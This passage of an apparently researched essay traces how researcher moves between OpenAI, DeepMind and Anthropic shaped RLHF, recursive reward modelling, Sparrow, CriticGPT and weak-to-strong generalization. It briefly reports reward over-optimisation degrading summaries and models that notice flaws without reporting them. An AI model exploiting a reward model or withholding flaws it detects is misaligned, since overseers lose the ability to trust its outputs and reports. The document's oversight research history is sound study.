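| Aim of being helpful, correct and harmless | Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", with one word changed |
| Quoted evidence | GopherCite |
| Hostile questions written by a language model | A 2022 DeepMind paper with Irving as last-named author |
| Specific rules with their own reward model | Largely new, though the rules resemble those for Google's LaMDA chatbot |
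| Dialogue as a way to help people judge AI | Debate, and related proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind |

Several of the DeepMind entries also involve Irving. He told Filan that he had co-written a survey of the harms that language models can cause and the paper on Gopher, the model behind GopherCite. The Sparrow team used the survey's categories to choose its rules. By 2022 Irving's work was part of DeepMind's research, so "DeepMind's prior work" can include work influenced by OpenAI.

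Irving's influence is easiest to see in DeepMind's choice of problem. Glaese and colleagues say they chose dialogue partly to gain experience for systems in which people and AI discuss whether an AI's behaviour is good, and they describe debate as the adversarial version of this. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*, a recruitment post from May 2022, likewise presents the team's recent safety papers as steps towards a larger plan that includes debate. In 2019 Irving said that OpenAI was looking for social scientists to study how people judge AI, and in 2022 he was trying to hire a cognitive scientist at DeepMind for much the same purpose.

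There is less evidence of Irving's involvement in Sparrow's core components. In the paper's list of contributions, he is one of three supervisors, with Lisa Anne Hendricks and Nat McAleese, and is credited with work on web search, data collection, evaluation and writing. He isn't listed among those who designed and built the reward models or the reinforcement learning. McAleese and Amelia Glaese led the technical work. But the list wouldn't include any advice Irving gave as a supervisor about what not to try.

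### Would DeepMind have got there anyway?

There is a good case that DeepMind would have built something like Sparrow without Irving. Of the Sparrow paper's 34 authors, he is the only one who also worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper, and most of the others have no known history at OpenAI. DeepMind had large language models and extensive expertise in reinforcement learning. It also had its own research programme on reward models, which Leike and his colleagues set out in 2018, before Irving arrived. One of its ideas was to have AI systems help people judge other AI systems, and Irving credited DeepMind with that version of the idea in his 2019 talk.

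Counting authors doesn't show how independent DeepMind's work was, because one senior researcher can decide what thirty others work on. DeepMind's earlier experiments are also weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because they dealt with games and the best-known ones were joint work with OpenAI. Still, by 2022 any well-funded lab could read how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. If Irving had never moved, DeepMind seems more likely to have done the work months later than not to have done it at all.

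But DeepMind could have used OpenAI's papers and code even if Irving had stayed at OpenAI. So showing that his move made no difference would not make Sparrow's date a fair estimate of when DeepMind would have built a similar system without OpenAI.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that a group outside OpenAI trained a summariser on human evaluations at about the same time as Irving's team, so someone would probably have combined preference learning with large language models eventually.

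Without OpenAI's example, DeepMind might have done what Google did with LaMDA. Google's researchers collected judgements on individual rules, much as the Sparrow team did, but they used supervised learning and ranked candidate replies instead of using reinforcement learning. DeepMind might have been content with that for some time, especially if Leike, who had led its work on reward models, had still left.

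## What did OpenAI gain when Jan Leike joined from DeepMind in 2021?

OpenAI gained a new head for its alignment team just as many of its senior safety researchers were leaving. Leike also brought a plan for training AI on tasks that people struggle to judge. The team he took over already had an RLHF method for language models that was nearly ready for customers, so OpenAI did not need him for that work. His influence is therefore easier to see in OpenAI's research on using AI to help people evaluate AI than in InstructGPT.

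### Leike's plan at DeepMind

Leike worked at DeepMind for four years. By December 2019 he led its agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical AGI group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Besides the two joint papers with OpenAI, his main work on preference learning at DeepMind was the research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018).

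The agenda is a plan for creating agents that behave as their users intend. A reward model learns what the user wants, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. This approach assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If the second assumption holds, people could train agents to do tasks that people cannot do themselves.

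For some tasks even judging is too hard. Few people can tell whether a long program in machine code is correct, and nobody can see at a glance what a new gene will do to an ecosystem. For such cases Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling:

1. People train an assistant, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, for example by summarising a long document or checking part of the work. These assisted judgements train a reward model for A₂.
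3. A₂ helps people judge A₃, and so on. Each agent takes on a broader task than the one before.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take people far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by judging their work.

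The obvious danger is that mistakes build up. If A₁ misses a kind of flaw, A₂ can learn to produce it, and A₂ then helps to judge A₃. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow or training could dampen them. When people divide up the judging, they also have to cover every aspect of the task, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. The researchers stressed that success was not guaranteed.

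Much of the plan Leike brought to OpenAI built on ideas that its own staff had developed. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for using AI assistants to help a person supervise a stronger system. They also took an analogy with complexity theory from Irving's work on debate. A route that visits every town on a map exactly once can be very hard to find, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Ordinary reward modelling resembles problems of this kind, which have the form "there is an x that passes the test φ(x)". The agent proposes x and the person applies the test. Adding an assistant gives "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y) holds", where the agent proposes x and the assistant responds with y. Every further assistant adds another layer, so the person can in principle handle much harder problems.

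### The team he took over

Christiano had led OpenAI's Reflection team since Irving left. The team's main result in that period was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues), which appeared in September 2020, a few months before Leike arrived.

After judges rewarded copied sentences in its 2019 experiment, the team switched to collecting judgements in batches. The researchers also gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the judges agreed with them. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team used largely the same algorithm as in 2019, but with larger models and almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

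In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those Reddit users had written for their own posts. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of the first model won about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles well without any training on news, so it had apparently learned something more general than what Reddit users like.

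Training the larger model with this method took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor, and the judges worked for thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether the same effort spent on writing better example summaries would have worked as well. They also found that training a model too hard against an early reward model made its summaries worse, and that the reward model eventually tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

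In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that the result seemed "production-ready". Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe ended up leading. Christiano left at the end of January 2021 and started a nonprofit for theoretical work, as he explained in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). He told TIME that he mainly wanted to return to theory, but that he also had less reason to stay after collaborators left to found Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported in September 2026 that he was becoming an OpenAI director.

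Leike took over OpenAI's alignment team in early 2021, when its future looked uncertain to outsiders. In the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one reader wondered what alignment research the company still had, and another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the team. The worry was reasonable, because most of OpenAI's interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network, stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, left to co-found Anthropic. Preference learning was in a stronger position because Lowe and several other experienced researchers had stayed, but Leike may still have kept it from shrinking.

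### InstructGPT

InstructGPT started from GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters that was better at continuing text than at doing what people asked. Leike told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, that if GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang.

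About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly through a screening test, provided the examples and judgements. Training followed the usual RLHF procedure, in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, many of them from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. For another set of about 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons.
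3. The model went through reinforcement learning on about 31,000 requests. The researchers applied the usual penalty for drift and mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, so that the model would not lose other skills.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Imitation accounted for part of this gain, and reinforcement learning added more. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

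This training made the model more useful and, even for the largest version, needed less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. It improved safety less. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased on standard tests and was more toxic when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was probably that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

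Leike and Lowe led the team, and the paper takes its definition of alignment from Leike's DeepMind agenda, which held that a model should act in accordance with its user's intentions. This may partly explain why the contractors judging answers for training had to put helpfulness first, even if a request was potentially harmful. But a company whose customers wanted a model that followed instructions would probably have made the same choice without the agenda. Christiano also had a similar idea of the goal, and described his new nonprofit as working on "intent alignment".

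The method came from OpenAI's earlier experiments. Four of the paper's nine primary authors (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano) had also worked on the 2020 summaries. OpenAI put the first InstructGPT version, trained by imitation alone, into use in January 2021, the month Christiano left. So the company had started turning this research into a product before Leike could have had much effect on it.

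Without Leike, OpenAI would probably still have released something very similar to InstructGPT. It is harder to say whether it would have done so by January 2022, because papers rarely show how much time a good manager saves.

### Helping people judge harder tasks

OpenAI's next projects look more like Leike's agenda. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) took on a task that people cannot judge quickly, because comparing two summaries of a novel fairly normally requires reading the novel. The researchers cut each book into sections and trained GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, a judge needed to read only the shorter summaries underneath. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data from people who had read the whole book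 would cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

The summaries usually mentioned important events but often left out key details or missed the wider context. They matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. The experiment showed that people could train a model on a task too long for them to check directly, but it did not yet show that the model would do the task well.

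"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) resembles the fantasy-novel example in Leike's agenda, in which assistants summarise a plot so that a person can judge the book. Wu and colleagues say that Leike's agenda directly inspired their approach, but they say the same of Christiano's iterated amplification. Christiano recalls that his team began this kind of work before he left OpenAI, and he and Leike both managed the project. Leike was also the only one of the seven authors who had not worked on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper, in which the team had suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. Leike therefore helped to finish a line of work that OpenAI would probably have pursued anyway.

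The case for Leike's influence is stronger for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), where he is the last-named author and Christiano is not an author. The team trained language models to point out flaws in summaries and showed these critiques to human judges, who found about 50% more flaws with this help. Assisted judges were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead.

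Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' critiques catching up with their ability to recognise a bad answer, so even large models may detect flaws that they do not mention. This is a serious problem for recursive reward modelling, because the judge relies on the assistant to point out flaws.

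The study tested the central part of the recursive procedure, whether an assistant makes people better judges, but did not use the assisted judgements to train a more capable model. Saunders and colleagues trace the idea to iterated amplification and debate as well as to recursive reward modelling, so it was not Leike's alone. More plausibly, Leike's contribution was to keep the work going. Irving and Christiano had both left OpenAI, and without a team leader who cared about this problem, the remaining researchers could easily have spent all their time improving the product.

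By August 2022 the idea had become official policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) presented learning from human feedback and helping people to evaluate AI as central aims, with the eventual goal of building a system that could help solve the remaining alignment problems. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* credits Leike as a co-author of the plan and summarises it as RLHF plus recursive reward modelling. Leike, who has worked at Anthropic since 2024, says on his website that he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research. His account is consistent with the similarity between the 2018 agenda and the 2022 plan.

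In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Filan, Leike said he thought RLHF would not be enough because it depends on people understanding in detail what a system is doing, which they would no longer do once AI systems did large amounts of research. He saw AI assistance for human judges as a natural continuation of RLHF.

Hiring Leike gave OpenAI someone with the authority to make his research agenda a priority, and perhaps a good deal of unpublished knowledge about what had and hadn't worked at DeepMind. OpenAI already knew about the agenda itself, which DeepMind had published in 2018 and OpenAI's summarisation team had cited in 2020.

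### What DeepMind lost

When Leike left, DeepMind lost the head of one of its alignment teams, who was also the lead author of its plan for reward modelling. It still had Irving, who had arrived about a year earlier, and it went on to publish GopherCite and Sparrow without Leike. Leike's best-known experiments at DeepMind were on games rather than language, so his departure probably delayed Sparrow less than Irving's would have.

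It is difficult to be more precise because it isn't clear from public information why Leike left, who took over his projects, or whether DeepMind dropped any of them. GopherCite and Sparrow show that the lab could continue without him, but not how much sooner it would have finished them if he had stayed.

Leike's move could have helped OpenAI and held back DeepMind at the same time, so even a modest delay would affect the comparison between the labs. If the move brought InstructGPT forward by one month and set Sparrow back by two, then about 90 of the 208 days between the two papers would be due to one researcher changing employer.

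## Can Anthropic, founded by OpenAI staff, show what would have happened without OpenAI?

Anthropic is a poor guide to what would have happened without OpenAI, because all its founders had worked there and its researchers took their training method from an OpenAI paper. It is more useful for judging whether preference learning still depended on OpenAI after those founders left. Research seems not to have depended on OpenAI much by then, though products may have.

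### How Anthropic began

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". They planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship with them. According to The New Indian Express's *Five things to know about Anthropic*, the group had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build AI, and launched Anthropic four weeks after leaving.

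International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which covers the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 share offering, lists seven founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that all seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions.

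Few of Anthropic's founders had specialised in preference learning. Dario Amodei had co-written the preference-learning papers of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Brown those of 2017 and 2019. The founders had more experience of building large language models. Five of them (Dario Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish) co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, Brown joined OpenAI in 2016, left for Google, and came back in 2018 to lead research engineering.

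Amodei explained the departure in an interview quoted by Contrary Research, an investor's research site. He said a group formed inside OpenAI "in the wake of making GPT-2 and GPT-3" around the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values, so someone also had to work on alignment. If that is right, the group's beliefs came from experiments it had run at OpenAI.

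Some of the founders were friends before they worked at OpenAI, though. Kaplan and Olah had already shared a house with the Amodeis in San Francisco, and Dario had once tutored Olah in maths. They could well have worked together without OpenAI, but it is much less clear that they would have known how to build something like GPT-3 by 2021.

### A first paper without reinforcement learning

Anthropic published its first paper on alignment, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in December 2021. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied how much cheap methods could achieve before anyone needed RLHF, which they described as complex and potentially costly. They used language models that Anthropic had trained, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

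The method that needed the fewest resources was a prompt, a text placed before the user's question. Two of the researchers wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but models given the prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers also wrote about 200 pairs of answers to test whether a model could identify the better answer in each pair. The prompt improved the scores, especially those of large models.

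A long prompt takes up room that the model could use for the conversation itself. So Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model to behave, without the prompt, as the original behaved with it:

loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

C is the prompt and X is the text that follows. p₀ gives the original model's probabilities with the prompt, and p gives the copy's without it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The copy was nearly as good as the version with the full prompt, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time.

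The team then tested when learning from comparisons works better than imitating good examples. Reward models did much better than imitation on tasks with many grades of quality, such as judging the summaries in OpenAI's 2020 dataset. They made little difference on pass-or-fail tasks, such as whether code passes its tests. The team also found that it needed fewer human judgements if it first trained the reward model on public data, such as ratings on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reversed.

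Askell and colleagues did not train any model by reinforcement learning. They cited OpenAI's summarization work as evidence that the full RLHF procedure worked on language. But their results suggest that a lab without RLHF in 2021 might have written a good prompt and gotten a passable assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues call this paper "concurrent work" in their account of InstructGPT. That is accurate about the timing, but Amanda Askell was an author of both papers, and the InstructGPT team borrowed Anthropic's definition of a good assistant. The phrase is therefore little evidence that the two groups reached similar ideas independently, although readers normally take it to mean that.

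### The assistant of 2022

Four months later, Bai and colleagues added the reinforcement learning. They hired workers through two online platforms to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

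People preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers 57% of the time, though the researchers advised caution because many of the writers' questions were easy. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of the two largest models when the tests gave no worked examples. This mattered to the argument for safety research, because labs would have had a reason to avoid RLHF if it had made their best models less capable.

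Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did worse than chance at judging the other. Earlier versions of the assistant told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection method. Workers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a dangerous request.

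They also kept collecting judgements on newer versions of the assistant for about five weeks. To test whether this helped, they trained two models on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only judgements of the earliest model's replies, while the other used a mixture from all stages of the project. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

Much of the recipe came from OpenAI. Bai and colleagues say they followed the approach of the 2020 work on summaries, and they used a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and others had developed at OpenAI. One detail shows how closely they followed it. They used the reward model's score directly as the reward, and remarked that there was "no good reason" to do so except that earlier work, such as the summaries project, had done the same. They also kept the usual penalty for drift, but made it tiny:

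total reward = score − 0.001 × D_KL

D_KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It was typically below 100, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and the researchers suspected that they could have left the penalty out. They also found that for much of training the gain in score grew with the square root of D_KL, so the model had to move about four times as far to double the gain.

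Anthropic's methods differed from OpenAI's in other respects. Unlike the InstructGPT team, Anthropic's researchers did not train the model on answers written by contractors before starting reinforcement learning. Their largest reward model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's, and they trained for harmlessness, which OpenAI had not. They also ignored some of OpenAI's practical advice, choosing workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring how often they agreed with the researchers. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenAI's summaries team.

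By December 2022, Anthropic had developed its own method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The method kept RLHF for helpfulness but replaced human judgements about harm with those of an AI system guided by written principles. OpenAI may deserve some credit for this method too, because Anthropic's researchers started from assistants they had trained with RLHF.

### How many of the authors came from OpenAI?

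Anthropic's author lists give a rough measure of how much of its research staff came from OpenAI:

| Authors who had... | 2021 paper (22 authors) | 2022 paper (31 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| co-written the GPT-3 paper | 8 (36%) | 8 (26%) |
| worked at OpenAI, at least | 9 (41%) | 9 (29%) |
| co-written OpenAI research on preference learning | 3 (14%) | 3 (10%) |

The same eight GPT-3 authors worked on both papers: Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Tom Henighan, Kaplan, Ben Mann and McCandlish. Olah brings the count to nine, and the three with published work on preference learning are Amodei, Brown and Askell. Everyone on the 2021 paper also worked on the 2022 one, so the percentages fall only because the later paper has nine more authors.

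Nine is a minimum, because the papers do not give their authors' earlier employers. Contrary Research counts 14 researchers who eventually followed Dario Amodei from OpenAI to Anthropic, including his sister Daniela, who is not an author of either paper. If that count is complete and the other 13 all worked on the 2022 paper, then 14 of its authors (45%), including Dario, came from OpenAI.

A headcount gives founders and new recruits the same weight, which understates OpenAI's influence. Former OpenAI staff ran Anthropic and decided what it worked on, but they were a minority of the people doing the detailed work. Three of the nine core contributors named in the 2021 paper had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Nine people wrote OpenAI's 2020 summaries paper, whose method Anthropic followed, and only one of them, Amodei, appears on Anthropic's papers.

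### The dispute between Habryka and Christiano

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, refused to count Anthropic as evidence that others would have developed RLHF. He objected in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became a huge success. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that in that time no lab focused on AI capabilities other than Anthropic had built its own RLHF system.

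Habryka's argument needs two corrections. The gap between GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, and ChatGPT, which it introduced in November 2022, was two and a half years, which strengthens his case. But he overlooked DeepMind, which had published GopherCite and Sparrow before ChatGPT came out. These projects help Christiano less than they seem to, because Habryka wanted examples unconnected to Christiano, and neither qualifies because Irving worked on both.

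Habryka also recalled that people's claims about RLHF had changed. Before ChatGPT, he said, its defenders claimed that the work might well not happen without them. They also argued that RLHF could not be very important commercially, because otherwise more researchers interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. He thought Christiano had said something similar, but allowed that he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had never believed RLHF would not happen. He said his team had done it before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it "later when it mattered".

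It is hard to imagine evidence that would refute the claim that other labs would have used RLHF sooner or later without OpenAI. Many companies used it after ChatGPT, but by then OpenAI had shown them that it worked. Labs' earlier choices are more informative. Google had money, strong language models and access to OpenAI's papers, but it still trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning. This is only one case, but it suggests that without OpenAI, other labs could have taken at least a year or two longer to use RLHF.

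More specifically, Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models even without the earlier RLHF research, and would then have invented RLHF "or something else equally good". Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he had moved to language models because GPT-3 worked so well. Habryka was unconvinced, because he thought Schulman was motivated by safety too. He expected that Schulman would not have pursued RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, saying that Schulman wanted to make useful things.

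Later events support Habryka's view of Schulman's motives. CNA's *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* reported that Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate more on alignment. But caring about alignment is no reason to avoid RLHF, which Christiano had worked on for the sake of alignment, so Schulman's move does not show what he would have done.

Even if Schulman would have developed RLHF in Christiano's place, that would show only that Christiano was replaceable within OpenAI, not that OpenAI made little difference. Schulman was one of OpenAI's founders, and GPT-3 was an OpenAI model. Without OpenAI, he would have worked somewhere else, with no GPT-3 to change his mind about language models.

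Christiano himself gave the best objection to his claim that doing RLHF early had been valuable. Most of the follow-up research did not work well with models as capable as GPT-3 and only began to work later, so the field could have studied other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later judged that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

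In a footnote, Christiano also estimated his effect on overall AI progress. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

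This estimate measures how much the research brought forward powerful AI, not how much earlier RLHF arrived. If RLHF contributes little to raw capability, it could have arrived two years early and still brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. The estimate is a response to critics who thought the research had dangerously accelerated AI, and it doesn't cover benefits to safety.

The two men ended up closer on that question than their first comments suggest. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks, which he called "not enormously far away". Neither estimate covers when another lab would have developed RLHF.

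### What Anthropic's record can still show

Habryka was right to exclude Anthropic from the evidence on whether RLHF would have appeared without Christiano and his colleagues, because Amodei had co-written four papers with Christiano or his team. But Anthropic's record is still useful for judging how easy it was by 2021 to take the method to a new organisation.

RLHF was very easy to take from OpenAI to a new company. Anthropic published a paper on its RLHF assistant about 15 months after it was founded. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that the company had raised $124 million in May 2021 and had about 40 staff in April 2022, the month the paper came out. By then it had trained its own language models and recruited its own people to judge their responses. Bai and colleagues, who wrote the paper, thought their procedure was somewhat simpler than OpenAI's.

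Anthropic probably learned much of the RLHF method from published papers. Only one of the 2020 summaries paper's authors had moved there, and he was busy running the company. The founders more likely brought the ability to train very large models and the knowledge that RLHF was worth the trouble, both of which would have saved time. A team of newcomers with the same money and papers would probably have needed longer than 15 months.

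Anthropic can therefore serve as a rough control for what OpenAI added after January 2021. If OpenAI had closed that month, Anthropic would probably still have produced a general assistant trained with RLHF in about the spring of 2022, so the research would have been delayed by weeks or months rather than years. This comparison doesn't fully remove OpenAI's influence, because Anthropic's researchers could learn from what OpenAI published or announced in 2021 and early 2022. But if OpenAI had closed, some of its staff would have taken their unfinished work elsewhere, perhaps to Anthropic.

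OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022, about 14 months before Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Part of that delay was a choice, as Anthropic's founders had told OpenAI that they expected to concentrate on research. If the benefit of RLHF comes mainly from what labs learn when millions of people use a model, OpenAI's contribution after 2021 was larger than the gap between the two papers suggests.

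None of this reaches back to the years before 2021, when Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI and some of them helped to develop RLHF.

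## Did moves after 2022 make the labs' safety work harder to compare?

Yes, because several leading safety researchers went from DeepMind to OpenAI or from OpenAI to Anthropic between 2023 and 2026, and took at least one research programme with them. These moves came too late to affect the RLHF papers of 2022, but they complicate comparisons of the labs' later work, which was largely research on training AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge.

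### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, after leading its alignment research for about three years. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his move to Anthropic later that month. According to Data Phoenix, an AI news site, Anthropic already had researchers working on scalable oversight, the study of how to help people supervise AI on hard tasks, and expected them to report to him. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

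Schulman followed in August 2024. The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* credits him with leading the later stages of training for the model behind ChatGPT, so he probably knew as much as anyone about using RLHF in a product. But he stayed only about six months. Anthropic confirmed his departure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year*. He then joined a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. He still seemed to be outside the three labs in September 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as one of several researchers at "openish companies". Schulman would count as a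 gain for Anthropic in a tally of moves, but he had little time to change the lab's research.

Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her work is relevant to preference learning because someone must define good behaviour before judges can reward it. Vallone said she had spent the past year on how models should respond to users who show emotional over-reliance or early signs of mental distress, a question she said had almost no established precedents (quoted in Field 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). If so, Anthropic's future work on this question will probably draw partly on what she learned at OpenAI.

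### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Glaese and colleagues listed four equal first contributors to Sparrow: Amelia (Mia) Glaese, Nat McAleese, Maja Trebacz and John Aslanides. The first three later joined OpenAI. Summify, a site that summarises videos, describes Glaese as a vice-president of research there, with teams working on alignment, human data and the coding agent Codex. MATS lists Trebacz at OpenAI, working on scalable oversight and systems that automatically review what coding agents do. Neither seems to have moved to Anthropic. McAleese's later career is less clear.

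At DeepMind, McAleese and Trebacz had helped people judge Sparrow by showing them evidence from the web. They soon worked on a similar problem at OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to help people judge computer code by pointing out mistakes.

A convincing critique can be wrong, and contractors may not notice what it has missed. The team therefore arranged for the contractors to know about at least one real mistake in most of the code:

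1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug. The contractor also checks that an existing critic model misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares three critiques by models with their own description, and rates each for whether it found the bug and how helpful it was overall.
3. The researchers use these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

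To get the final critique, the software searches through 28 samples and picks the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + m × number of passages criticised

A larger m favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring bugs, and in more than 80% for bugs that contractors had planted. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. The researchers estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

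Three of the paper's six authors (McAleese, Trebacz and Leike) had come from DeepMind. All the authors except Leike share equal credit, but McAleese and Trebacz probably had a leading part in the work, because only they are named on OpenAI's announcement of it. Leike had left for Anthropic by the time the paper came out, but according to a footnote he did the work while at OpenAI.

CriticGPT was still an OpenAI project. The team built on OpenAI's 2022 research on models that criticise summaries, and used OpenAI's models, contractors and ChatGPT data. But Leike, Wu and Yeh traced the 2022 research partly to recursive reward modelling, which came from DeepMind.

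### The programme that followed Leike

CriticGPT was an attempt to make human judges better. Leike's other main project in his last year at OpenAI was to find out what happens if the judge remains worse than the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, could not test this on AI that surpasses people at everything, so they used a small model in place of the human judge:

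1. They trained a small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy. This model became the teacher.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching. This was the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

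PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. A student might score higher because a large model may already understand the task from its initial training on text, in which case the teacher only has to show it which task to do.

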